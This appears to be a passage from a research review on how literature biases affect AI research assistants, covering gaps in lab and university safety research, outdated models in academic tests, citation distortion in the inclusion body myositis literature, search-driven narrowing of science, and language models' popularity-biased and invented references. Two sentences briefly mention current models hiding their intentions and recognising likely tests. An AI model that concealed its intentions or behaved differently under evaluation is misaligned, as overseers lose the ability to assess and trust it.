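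Strauss and colleagues found that the companies' safety papers concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias now comes almost entirely from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for keywords about risks that arise once people use a product, such as misinformation, persuasion, medical use and copyright. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The companies had 8 papers on misinformation, and the universities had 53. No paper from either group dealt with addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them.

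These percentages are probably too low, because a keyword search misses papers that use other words. For example, a search for "hallucinations" wouldn't find a paper about "untruthful" answers. The companies also had 24 papers on accuracy to the universities' 28, about twice the universities' rate for their size. Since the universities reached only 6% themselves, replacing laboratory papers with university papers would not fill most of the gaps.

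Some gaps also depend on how papers are classified. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, reviewed 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found none specifically on multi-agent safety, which deals with the risks that arise when AI systems interact. But DeepMind had published more general papers on how AI systems interact, and an assistant could reasonably use those to answer a question about the risks.

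Despite these gaps, laboratory papers offer good reasons to rely on them. A laboratory can study its newest model before anyone else has access to it, examine its internal workings, and post the results on its website the same day. It also has records that outsiders lack. Strauss and colleagues list user conversation logs, safety incident reports, fine-tuning data and internal test results. If a user asks how the newest model behaves when it identifies a likely test, the developer's report may be the only evidence.

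The same privileged access makes the results hard to check, because outside researchers often can't repeat the work. The laboratories also choose what to release. Strauss and colleagues found signs that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they cite reports that the company may be withholding papers for competitive reasons. An assistant should therefore be careful about inferring that a risk is small because a laboratory has published nothing about it, whether or not the assistant's model favours the company that built it.

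### Old models in academic tests

Papers from outside the laboratories are often about models that have already been overtaken. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how large this delay is. They searched an open index of research for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested named language models on practical tasks, mainly in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They found 18,574. For each paper, they compared the most capable model it tested with the most capable model publicly available at the time of the test:

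gap = ECI(best available model) − ECI(best model tested)

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, with OpenAI's GPT-5 set at 150. Among the 12,668 papers for which Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate the gap, the median was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model in new papers was still GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024.

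The exact size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when the researchers ran their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raised the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowered it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure. The gap may be smaller there because those researchers were more careful, or because the 180-day assumption is too short. The typical paper was still behind the best available model under every assumption they tried.

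An assistant could easily pass these old results on as current ones. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than the particular model tested. If an abstract reports that language models struggle with legal reasoning, an assistant that reads only the abstract can't warn the user that the test used a weak or outdated model. Papers also often omit settings that affect results. Among papers that tested models with an optional reasoning mode, only 2.2% of abstracts stated whether it was on. Of the full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor could check, 21.2% did.

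The gap also keeps growing after the test. If researchers test a model in January 2025 and a user asks about the result in December 2026, the answer is out of date by the original gap plus nearly two years of progress. An assistant that relies only on academic evaluations will therefore tend to underrate what current AI can do.

The audit doesn't show that any particular finding would change with a newer model, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun the tests. They had expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference. They studied applied fields, not alignment. If alignment papers have a similar delay, an assistant might underestimate both how well a current model can hide its intentions and how much it can help researchers detect hidden intentions.

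Gringras and Salahshoor released a free tool that estimates the gap for a given paper. More simply, an assistant could name the model and the date of the test whenever it cites a test result, and say so if the paper doesn't report the date.

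## How citations created a false consensus about a muscle disease

An assistant can have every relevant paper and still mislead its user if it relies on citations to decide which papers matter. Citations record what authors chose to mention, and authors can overlook contrary evidence for years. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) follows one medical claim through the literature and shows in detail how this happens.

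Inclusion body myositis is the most common muscle disease of older people. *Sporadic Inclusion Body Myositis at the Crossroads* (Guglielmi, Cheli and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a slow loss of strength that ends in severe disability, with no lasting treatment. The claim at issue is that beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and damages them.

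At least 200 journal articles had presented this claim as likely or established. Greenberg, a neurologist, examined the citations these articles gave for it. He did not test whether the claim was true.

### One claim, 242 papers

Greenberg searched PubMed, a large index of medical research, for English-language papers that might connect muscle disease with beta amyloid or the molecules that cells make it from. Of the 766 papers he found, 242 discussed these molecules in inclusion body myositis. He copied every statement about the claim from those papers and noted the sources cited for each one. A colleague checked this work for 17% of the papers, including all those with original data on the claim.

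Greenberg then drew a network in which each paper is a point and each citation is an arrow. Of its 675 citations, 636 supported the claim, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical. An ordinary citation index counts every mention of a paper, whatever the reason, but Greenberg's network includes only citations about this claim, so it shows what evidence the claim's supporters relied on.

To find the most authoritative papers, he used a method that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg had developed for ranking web pages. It gives each paper two scores:

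authority of a paper = sum of the hub scores of all papers that cite it

hub score of a paper = sum of the authority scores of all papers it cites

A computer repeats the two sums, rescaling the scores each time, until the scores stop changing. Suppose two reviews both cite data papers A and B, and another article cites only data paper C. If every hub score starts at 1, A and B each get an authority score of 2, and C gets 1. Each review's hub score then rises to 4, while the other article's stays at 1. In the next round, before rescaling, A and B each score 8 and C still scores 1. C's share of the total authority has fallen from 20% to 6%, and it keeps falling with each round, although nobody has found anything wrong with C.

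The ten most authoritative papers in Greenberg's network all supported the claim. Five described experiments on animals or cell cultures, one was a review, and only four contained data on whether patients' muscles had the abnormal molecules. Those four came from a single laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. The four papers also lacked counts of affected fibres, and their chemical markers could not reliably distinguish beta amyloid from its precursor.

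Six other papers contained data that contradicted or weakened the claim. Three came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical muscle sample contains thousands of fibres. Two others came from the same laboratory as the four authoritative papers. Its researchers had found the precursor molecules in regenerating muscle from patients with several other diseases, so the molecules could not be specific to inclusion body myositis.

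### Citation bias, amplification and invention

Greenberg attributes the claim's success to three distortions. The first, citation bias, is the systematic neglect of papers whose content conflicts with a claim. The four supportive data papers received 94% of the 214 citations to original data, or about 50 each, while the six contrary papers received 6%, or about two each. In one of the contrary papers, the laboratory that produced the four supportive ones reported that immune cells invading the muscle also produce beta amyloid, and that this happens in other inflammatory muscle diseases. The laboratory never cited these data again, though it cited other original data on beta amyloid 104 times.

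This neglect need not be deliberate. Greenberg points out that researchers have little more to write about something they failed to find. Many later researchers may not have known about the contrary data, because no review article mentioned them. Even direct criticism is easy to miss. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, studied papers that had drawn a published critical letter. In the first years after the letter, only about 10% of citations to such papers in elite general journals came with a citation to the letter. The figure was about 15% in a group of physics journals, and both figures fell over time.

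Amplification is the growth of a belief through citations to papers that have no data on it. In Greenberg's network, most of the amplification came from four reviews by one research group. He measured this with citation paths, which are chains of papers in which each cites the next. If ten papers cite a review that cites four data papers, those 14 citations create 40 two-step paths to the data. Each new paper that cites the review adds four more. The four reviews lay on 95% of all paths in the network, compared with 8% for four papers picked at random.

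Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold and the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The contrary view had 28 paths. These totals exaggerate the imbalance, since the same few citations recur in thousands of paths, but they still show how heavily later authors depended on a few summaries.

Invention is the creation of apparent facts through citation. In one paper, researchers had suggested that deposits of beta amyloid "may represent early changes" of the disease. In a later paper, researchers cited this as evidence that the deposits come before other damage, which they stated as fact. Some version of this claim about timing appears in 27 papers, supported by 37 citations. Nine of those citations led to papers that had nothing on timing. Greenberg also counts it as invention when researchers cite contrary data as support. One laboratory had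 found no beta amyloid or precursor protein in three of five patients, yet researchers cited its results as confirmation in three papers.

Greenberg also found citation bias or invention in eight of nine funded grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. He had requested 27, and the agency released only the nine that seemed most relevant, so the result can't be generalized to all funded proposals.

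In a simulation, Greenberg changed the network so that every supportive statement also cited equivalent contrary evidence available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities. This result is partly built into the simulation, because adding citations to a paper tends to raise its authority. But it does show that neglect alone could explain the contrary papers' low standing, and Greenberg found no paper that had tried to refute them.

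The consensus was false in that the evidence did not justify so much confidence, but the claim itself may still be partly right. According to *Emerging therapies in idiopathic inflammatory myopathies* (2025), researchers still debate whether the immune system or muscle degeneration drives the disease. Recent evidence suggests that inflammation comes first, but deposits of beta amyloid and other proteins remain part of the case for degeneration.

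### What a literature tool would conclude

Nobody appears to have tested an AI tool on Greenberg's network, so the following steps are inferred from how such tools work. Suppose a user asks whether beta amyloid damages muscle in inclusion body myositis.

OpenScholar, a literature assistant that Asai, He and colleagues (2024) describe in *OpenScholar*, uses citation counts twice in its first step, choosing which papers to read. One of its searches keeps the ten most cited papers for each keyword, and its final ranking adds a citation score to each passage's relevance score. A data paper with about two citations would probably miss the top ten, while one with about 50 would have a good chance of making it. OpenScholar also searches by meaning and through a web search engine, so it could still find the contrary papers, but their low citation counts would put them at a disadvantage in the final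 ranking.

When the tool reads the papers it has selected, it may rely on the most authoritative ones. These all support the claim, and the reviews don't mention the contrary data, so the tool would probably report that beta amyloid damages the muscle and cite real papers in support.

Some tools also count how many papers agree. A guide from SMU Libraries, at a university in Singapore, describes the Consensus Meter, a feature of the search tool Consensus. Asked whether chess training improves children's school performance, it sorted 17 studies into 7 that answered "yes", 2 "possibly", 4 "mixed" and 4 "no". It also shows signs of quality, such as how many of the studies are randomised trials. For beta amyloid, the result would depend heavily on what the tool counted:

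| What the tool counts | For the claim | Against it or weakening it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most authoritative papers | 10 | 0 |
| Citations about the claim, leaving out neutral ones | 636 | 21 |
| Papers with original data from patients | 4 | 6 |

Counting citations gives 97% support, while counting the papers with data gives 40%. Even 40% may overstate the support, because all four supportive papers came from one laboratory and a simple count treats them as independent.

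Finally, the tool may check its citations. OpenScholar checks whether the passages it retrieved support the statements in its answer. This would catch a made-up reference, but it could miss an invented fact such as the claim about timing. The later paper states that the deposits come first, so the claim would pass the check. To find the problem, the tool would have to open the earlier paper and notice that the paper only suggested this.

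A careful tool could avoid all of these mistakes by finding and reading the original data. Some evidence from human reviewers suggests that this helps. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* covers reviews of whether cholesterol-lowering diets help people who already have heart disease. Reviewers who cited more of the four available trials were more likely to reach no clear conclusion.

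*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) estimates how much AI systems that do research would magnify a one-sided literature. Chauhan starts with the gap between how often a literature presents hypotheses as successful and how often they hold up, which in psychology is put at 0.56 (92% versus 36%). Chauhan then assumes that retrieval favours positive evidence by a factor of 1.4, writing by 1.3 and automated evaluation by 1.2, which multiply to about 2.18.

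These factors are rough estimates, as Chauhan acknowledges, not measurements of a working system. The retrieval factor is also based partly on how rarely researchers publish null results, which the original gap already reflects. The argument that small biases can compound is reasonable, but little evidence supports the figure of 2.18.

Greenberg studied one claim about one disease, and he chose it for its importance to patients, not as a typical case. Citation bias exists elsewhere, but its size varies a lot. *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* reports that researchers cited successful trials of a clot-dissolving drug nearly ten times as often as trials with negative results. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* reports a smaller bias for the plastic ingredient bisphenol A, with studies that found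 harm only 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that didn't. The pattern in alignment could be different again, since its writers often link to forum posts, which a network built from a journal index would miss.

### Whether published disagreement is thinning

Language models could make contrary evidence even harder to find if they write about earlier work less critically than people do. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language technology. They removed each sentence that contained a citation, almost 64,000 in total, and asked six models to write a new one that cited real papers. They gave the models the surrounding sentences, the section heading, the paper's title, venue and year, and the number of works to cite.

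Another model then labelled each original and each replacement as supporting, contrasting or merely mentioning the cited work. Of the human-written sentences, 21% were supporting, 19% contrasting and 60% mentioning. Only 10.7% to 17.2% of the models' sentences were contrasting, depending on the model. When the original was contrasting, the replacement was also contrasting in just 35% to 51% of cases and supporting in 12.5% to 31%. One paper cited evidence that language models fail to apply an understanding of other minds when making decisions. GPT-5.1 replaced this with the claim that such an understanding can emerge in language models, and cited a different paper.

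Liu and colleagues ran several checks to rule out other explanations. A second model acting as judge found even fewer contrasting replacements. Three people also labelled a sample of 77 sentences. By majority vote, they found contrast in 26% of the originals and 18% of GPT-5.1's replacements, a difference of about six sentences. Letting GPT-5.1 search the web made almost no difference, as 10.2% of its sentences contrasted with search and 10.9% without.

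The experiment is still only weak evidence about whether disagreement is disappearing from published research. The models had to guess a missing sentence without knowing the paper's results, and a neutral or friendly guess is often the safest. A researcher who drafts a paper with a model can tell it which earlier findings to dispute and can rewrite its output. The "contrasting" label also covers sentences about competing methods that a paper improves on, so many of the lost sentences may not have been criticism.

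When choosing on their own, the models in the experiment tended to pick older and more highly cited work. But Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found that researchers who started writing with language models cited slightly newer and less cited work. If authors don't simply accept a model's choice of papers, they may not accept its tone either.

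Large studies of published papers have not settled the question because they measured other things. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 69,209 health informatics papers. The papers that a classifier identified as written with a model's help had more references, on a wider range of topics, but the study did not record whether their authors agreed with the work they cited. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that most long-running trends in 2.5 million papers continued after 2022. It tracked vocabulary, topics, structure and collaboration, but not criticism.

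The best baseline for how often papers express disagreement dates from before language models were common. Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, searched papers published from 2000 to 2015 for phrases that signal disagreement. These phrases appeared in 0.31% of sentences with citations overall, but in only 0.06% in mathematics and computer science. The overall rate barely changed over those years. Running the same searches on papers published since 2022 would test more directly whether disagreement has become rarer.

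## Whether online search and AI tools have narrowed science

Greenberg showed how a few reviews came to dominate one medical debate. Search tools could have a similar effect on whole fields if they lead researchers to the same papers. This would cause epistemic narrowing, a loss of variety in the sources, claims or research directions that people encounter. Researchers were arguing about this possibility long before AI assistants existed.

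### When journals went online

In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), the sociologist James Evans combined a database of 34 million articles with records of which journal issues were available online between 1998 and 2005. He compared each journal only with itself as more of its issues went online, so lasting differences between journals could not distort the result. He also adjusted for how long the citing articles were, how many references they contained and the general trend over time.

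As more issues went online, researchers cited newer articles and fewer of them. In Evans's model, putting another 15 years of a journal's issues online lowers the average age of references from 5.6 years to less than 4.5. Putting five more years of issues online, both free and through commercial archives, cuts the number of different articles cited from a typical journal each year from 600 to 200. Commercial access also concentrated citations on fewer articles, although free access slightly reduced concentration within journals. The drop in the number of articles cited was most noticeable in the life sciences and less so in business and law, according to *Research Publications Online* (2008), a news release from the US National Science Foundation.

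These figures are relative to what would otherwise have happened. The actual number of different articles researchers cited rose every year from 1965 to 2005, and Evans claims it would have risen faster without online access.

Evans suggests that searching had replaced browsing. A researcher leafing through printed volumes had to pass many older and loosely related articles, and sometimes found a use for one. A search skips these, and the links in an online article lead straight to widely cited work. On this view, the poor indexing of print libraries helped researchers by making them browse. The explanation fits surveys of how researchers use libraries, but Evans did not observe anyone searching or browsing.

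Citing fewer articles could also be an improvement. In a comment under an online copy of Evans's paper, Stevan Harnad, an advocate of open access to research, argued that researchers used to cite whatever their libraries could afford, but could pick the best once everything was available. Citation counts alone can't show whether researchers stopped citing weak papers or valuable ones. Evans's adjustment for time also assumes a steady yearly change. Journals went online quickly from the late 1990s, so the effect of anything else that sped up in those years could appear in the model as an effect of online access.

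### Two ways to measure concentration

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They counted the citations that more than 27 million papers received, and measured concentration in three ways. They calculated the share of papers with at least one citation, the share of papers needed to account for most citations, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market:

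H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one paper's share of all citations. Ten papers with equal shares give an index of 0.10, and 20 give 0.05. The index therefore tends to fall as a literature grows, even if citations are spread no more equally than before.

All three measures showed citations spreading out. Among medical papers from 1990, the most cited 24% received 80% of the citations that came within two years. Among those from 2005, the most cited 33% received that share. The equivalent figure rose from 23% to 28% in the natural sciences and engineering, and from 19% to 28% in the social sciences. Only the humanities showed no trend.

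Both studies could be right. Suppose researchers cite 100,000 different articles one year and 130,000 ten years later, because the literature has grown. If they would have cited 150,000 without online access, Larivière and colleagues would record a broadening and Evans a narrowing. Evans's method can suggest what online access did, but not whether science as a whole became narrower. Larivière and colleagues measured the overall trend and acknowledged that they had no data on which papers were online. They still argued that Evans's effect must be marginal or an artefact, since it did not appear in the totals. This doesn't quite follow, because growth in the literature could have outweighed the effect. Growth probably contributed more than the internet to their own result too, because citations in medicine and the natural sciences began to spread out around 1990, before most journals were online.

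Later studies kept disagreeing, partly because of papers that nobody cites. Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023), in *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, found that the share of papers still uncited after ten years fell from 34% for those published in 1980 to 11% for those published in 2010. Because of this fall, leaving out uncited papers can reverse a study's conclusion about whether citations have become more concentrated. Suppose five papers from an early year receive 0, 0, 4, 4 and 4 citations, and five from a later year receive 1, 1, 4, 4 and 4. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, falls from 0.40 to 0.26. Without the uncited papers, the early year has only three papers, all with 4 citations, so the coefficient rises from 0 to 0.26.

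Kozlowski and colleagues found the same reversal in real data from 1980 to 2020:

| What the researchers count | Change in concentration with uncited papers | Change without them |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that each year's papers later receive | Falls by 5% to 8% | Falls by up to 2.5% |
| References that each year's papers make | Falls by 5% to 8% | Rises by 4% to 7% |

They prefer the top row, which includes uncited papers and supports Larivière's earlier conclusion. But most of the fall in concentration happened between 1990 and about 2005 or 2010. Since then, concentration has been flat or rising, depending on the method. The share of citations going to the most cited 1% of papers also stayed at about 10% throughout. More papers now get a first citation, but one citation does little to raise a paper's rank in a search engine that sorts by popularity.

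### How popular papers stay popular

Google says that its academic search engine, Google Scholar, takes citations into account when it ranks results, but it does not publish the formula. For *Google Scholar's Ranking Algorithm*, Beel and Gipp studied the effect of citations in 1,561 searches from November 2008, which returned 1,364,757 results. In searches of the full text, papers with more than 1,000 citations made up 0.8% of all results but 16.7% of first places, while papers with no citations made up 23.3% of results but only 10.8% of first places. Some searches showed no relation between citations and position. *Does Google Scholar contain all highly cited documents (1950-2013)?* (2014) reports a stronger pattern in 64 searches, with an average correlation of 0.9 between a document's citation count and its position. Google may have changed the ranking since then.

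Recommender systems, which suggest papers based on what researchers have read or cited, can favour popular work without using citation counts directly. One reason is that they learn from incomplete records. A system may treat a paper as unsuitable because a researcher did not cite it, even if the researcher never saw it. *Biases in Scholarly Recommender Systems* (Färber, Coutinho and Yuan, 2023) describes an experiment in which almost 95% of a system's recommendations came from the researcher's own field. When the experimenters adjusted for each paper's chance of being seen, the share fell to 82%.

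The survey also covers a test on data from CiteULike, a site where researchers saved and shared references. About 99% of the papers there had fewer than 50 interactions with users, and all four recommendation methods suggested popular papers more often. Some of this may be deserved, since good papers attract readers. Färber and colleagues found no published figures for some other biases in scholarly data, such as how often researchers choose a paper because their peers did.

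Two studies suggest that a high position in a list brings a paper more readers and citations. Dietrich (2007), in *The Importance of Being First*, found that astronomy preprints at the top of arXiv's daily list received about twice as many citations as those further down. But authors can aim for the top by timing their submissions, and those who do may have stronger papers. Feenberg, Ganguli and colleagues (2017), in *It's Good to Be First*, ran a better test using the US National Bureau of Economic Research's weekly email of new economics papers, which lists them in an effectively random order. Readers were about 30% more likely to view, download and later cite the papers listed first.

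The effect on citations is less certain further down the list. In the 2015 working-paper version, Feenberg and colleagues reported that a lower position reduced views and downloads but not citations, and that the last paper on the list also had an advantage.

If a search engine ranks papers by citations and a higher rank brings more citations, rank and citations reinforce each other. Suppose two equally good papers have 11 and 10 citations, and the engine always lists the more cited one first. If second place brings 10 new citations a year and first place brings 30% more, or 13, the papers will have 76 and 60 citations after five years, and the gap will have grown from 1 to 16. If the engine had alternated the order, the gap would have stayed at about 1.

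As long as first place brings only 30% more citations, this loop can't push the leading paper's total above 1.3 times the other's. The gap can grow much larger if readers stop seeing the second paper at all. Beel and Gipp cite a study of web search in which about 90% of clicks went to results on the first page. An AI assistant that opens only five results has an even sharper cut-off.

### AI use in 41 million papers

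Evans co-wrote a newer study of whether AI itself has narrowed science, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026). The team analysed 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75%.

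Individual scientists seemed to benefit greatly from AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and started leading projects 1.37 years earlier. But AI may appeal to people who would have done well anyway. To check this, Hao and colleagues matched scientists who adopted AI in the third year of their careers with others who had similar early records but never used it. By the tenth year, the adopters had 24% more citations a year and published 10% more papers. These gains are still worthwhile, but their smaller size suggests that most of the original difference reflects who takes up AI.

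To measure the range of topics, the team turned each paper into a vector p of 768 numbers with a newer version of SPECTER, the encoder from Kirchner and colleagues' study. For a sample of papers, the team calculated the average vector c and then the distance from this centre to the most distant paper:

knowledge extent = maximum of |pᵢ − c|

With two numbers per paper instead of 768, four papers might lie at (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4). Their centre is (0, 0), and their knowledge extent is 4. If the last two papers moved in to (0, 2) and (0, −2), the extent would fall to 3.

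In each discipline, the team drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers, compared their extents, and repeated this 1,000 times. The samples had to be the same size because a larger one is more likely to contain an unusual paper. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

The 4.63% is a difference in distance, so it doesn't mean scientists studied 4.63% fewer topics. The measure depends on the single most distant paper in each sample, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, of how evenly papers spread across topics. Shared vocabulary could explain part of both results, because two abstracts that mention neural networks may get similar vectors even if one is about rocks and the other about tumours.

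More importantly, the study compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Science as a whole would become narrower only if AI papers displaced more varied work, rather than adding to the research scientists would have done anyway. AI papers made up 0.75% of the total, so any such effect across the whole period was probably small, though their share is growing quickly.

The other headline figure, a 22% drop in scientists' engagement with one another, is also about papers. Hao and colleagues took all the papers that cite the same earlier paper and counted how often they cite one another. If n papers cite the original and there are k citations among them, then

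engagement = 2k / (n(n − 1))

Ten citing papers form 45 pairs. If one paper cites the other in 9 of these pairs, engagement is 20%. A 22% reduction would bring it to 15.6%, or about 7 pairs. Hao and colleagues interpret the lower figure for AI papers as a sign that researchers gather around a popular paper without building on each other's work, and so may duplicate it.

That reading is reasonable, but the ratio also tends to fall as a paper becomes more popular, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of references that authors include. AI papers receive about twice as many citations a year as other papers, so their popularity could account for some of the 22%.

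Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data. A topic's share of AI papers had little relation to earlier citations or funding priorities, but it was higher when titles and abstracts used words such as "data" and "dataset" more often. This correlation grew from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. It may be partly circular, because papers that use AI tend to mention their datasets. Still, the explanation makes sense for methods that need many examples to learn from.

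### From data analysis to literature search

Most of the AI in this study analysed data. Common methods included support vector machines, which sort examples into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which are good at recognising images. Language models became one of the most common methods only recently. A biologist who found papers with a chatbot but didn't mention AI in the title or abstract would probably have counted as a non-user. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in 4.8 million papers published since 2023, but they call this evidence preliminary, and it probably misses such users too. We therefore can't use the 4.63% or the 22% to estimate how much a literature assistant narrows what its users read.

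The more direct evidence on AI search points towards more varied reading. Kusumegi and colleagues compared visitors who reached arXiv through Bing, after Microsoft added an AI chatbot to it, with those who came through Google. The Bing users opened a more varied set of documents and were 26.3% more likely to open books, perhaps because a language model can find relevant passages deep inside a long text. Researchers who wrote with language models were also 11.9% more likely to cite books. Kusumegi and colleagues caution that books may include a field's standard works, so people who read more books could still be paying more attention to the classics.

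Better search would not prevent narrowing that begins when researchers choose their topics. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) warns that scholars may choose subjects that suit AI and attract attention over more relevant ones. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) suggests that AI could make it easier to explore ideas close to existing knowledge while discouraging exploration further away, but considers the overall effect on scientific creativity unsettled.

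For an AI research assistant, the popularity loop is the more immediate concern. An assistant that relies on a citation-ranked search engine will see well-known papers first, before any preference of its own for famous work has an effect. It can also counter this more easily than a person can, because reading the fifth page of results takes a researcher an afternoon but takes an assistant little time. A developer could also have it include some rarely cited papers every time. Dietrich suggested randomising the order of arXiv's list, which would also work for search results that are about equally relevant.

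Evans's point about browsing may apply more strongly to an assistant than to a search engine. Someone who scans search results sees the titles of papers they don't open, but someone who reads only a finished answer does not. A list of the papers that the assistant found but did not use would let the reader see some of those titles.

The pull towards data could affect assistants that help researchers choose what to study. In alignment, sycophancy is easy to measure with a scored test, but most questions in agent foundations are not. An assistant that recommends projects with measurable results may steer newcomers away from theory even if its literature search is balanced.

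## Which papers language models recommend

A language model can favour famous papers even without a search engine, because they appear more often in its training text. Researchers measure this by asking a model to name papers without search and comparing its choices with those of human authors.

### Filling in missing references

In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) took 166 machine-learning papers from four leading conferences and hid which works their introductions cited. They gave GPT-4 each paper's introduction, abstract, authors and conference, and asked it to suggest a work for every missing reference. All the papers had appeared online after GPT-4's training text ended, so the model could not have memorised their reference lists.

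The team checked which suggestions were real by looking up their titles and authors in Semantic Scholar, a large index of research. About 64% of GPT-4's suggestions matched a real work. When the team told GPT-4 which ones did not exist and asked for replacements, the share rose to about 87%.

The real papers GPT-4 suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the human authors' references. Part of this gap arose because GPT-4 invented references more often when the authors had cited something obscure. But when the team compared the real suggestions only with the references they replaced, the gap was still 1,257. GPT-4's suggestions also had more citations than human choices from the same period, so the gap was not only due to the authors citing newer papers, which had had less time to collect citations. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 showed the same tendency.

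A second study, *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025), covers many more fields. It samples 10,000 papers published between 1999 and 2021 in highly ranked journals. This time the researchers gave GPT-4o only each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked it for as many references as the paper contained. Of the nearly 275,000 references it produced, 43% matched a record in SciSciNet, a database of scientific papers. The matching was strict, so the true share is probably higher.

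About 90% of these real references were among the most cited 10% of papers from their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%. They had more citations even when the team compared them with only the most cited of each paper's own references. For example, if GPT-4o produced 10 real references for a paper that had 25, the team compared those 10 with the 10 most cited of the 25.

| Real suggestions compared with human choices | 166 machine-learning papers, GPT-4 | 10,000 papers from many fields, GPT-4o |
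|---|---|---|
| Citations | Median higher by 1,326 | Over 60% in the top 1%, more than twice the human share |
| Age | Older | Same median year |
| Venue | Similar mix of conferences and journals | More from the most prestigious journals |

In the larger study, GPT-4o's references were newer overall than the human ones only because the invented ones had recent dates. The ten most common journals show the effect on venues. *PLOS ONE*, a very large journal that does not select papers for their importance, is in the human authors' top ten but not in GPT-4o's, which includes *Cell* and *JAMA*.

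Only 8.8% of GPT-4o's real suggestions appeared in the reference list of the paper in question, so it was not just reproducing those lists. But 28.7% of the real suggestions came up for more than one paper, which suggests that GPT-4o tends to recommend the same papers repeatedly. Human authors also reuse well-known papers, so showing a bias would require comparing this figure with a human baseline.

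### An audit of ten models

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for important papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The AI topics included alignment techniques for language models, training on human feedback and safety benchmarks. Naser looked up the resulting 69,557 references in three databases and scored how well each one matched:

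score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. If a model gives the right authors and year but its title and the real one share 6 of their 10 distinct words, the reference scores 36 for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, a total of 76. In the main results, any reference scoring below 80 counts as invented, including this one.

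That rule is too strict. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real. The table therefore gives both the strict count and a looser one that accepts scores of 65 or higher. Open-access papers are free for anyone to read.

| Model | Invented, strict count | Invented, looser count | Open access | Median citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
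| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% | 91.8% | 1,036 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% | 90.0% | 1,133 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% | 85.8% | 668 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% | 86.5% | 630 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% | 77.5% | 743 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% | 78.4% | 359 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% | 83.1% | 731 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% | 82.5% | 743 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% | 83.9% | 675 |
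| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% | 77.3% | 362 |

The last two columns cover only references that passed the strict test. For comparison, Naser puts the usual open-access share of published research at 50% to 55%, and the median citation count in these four fields at 50 to 100.

These comparisons probably overstate the bias. The prompts asked for the "most important and influential papers" or the most significant recent advances, and a good answer to either should list papers with far more citations than a typical paper has. The open-access baseline covers all fields, whereas AI researchers post much of their work on arXiv, where it is free to read. The studies by Algaba and colleagues are a fairer test because they compare a model's references with those that experts chose for the same task.

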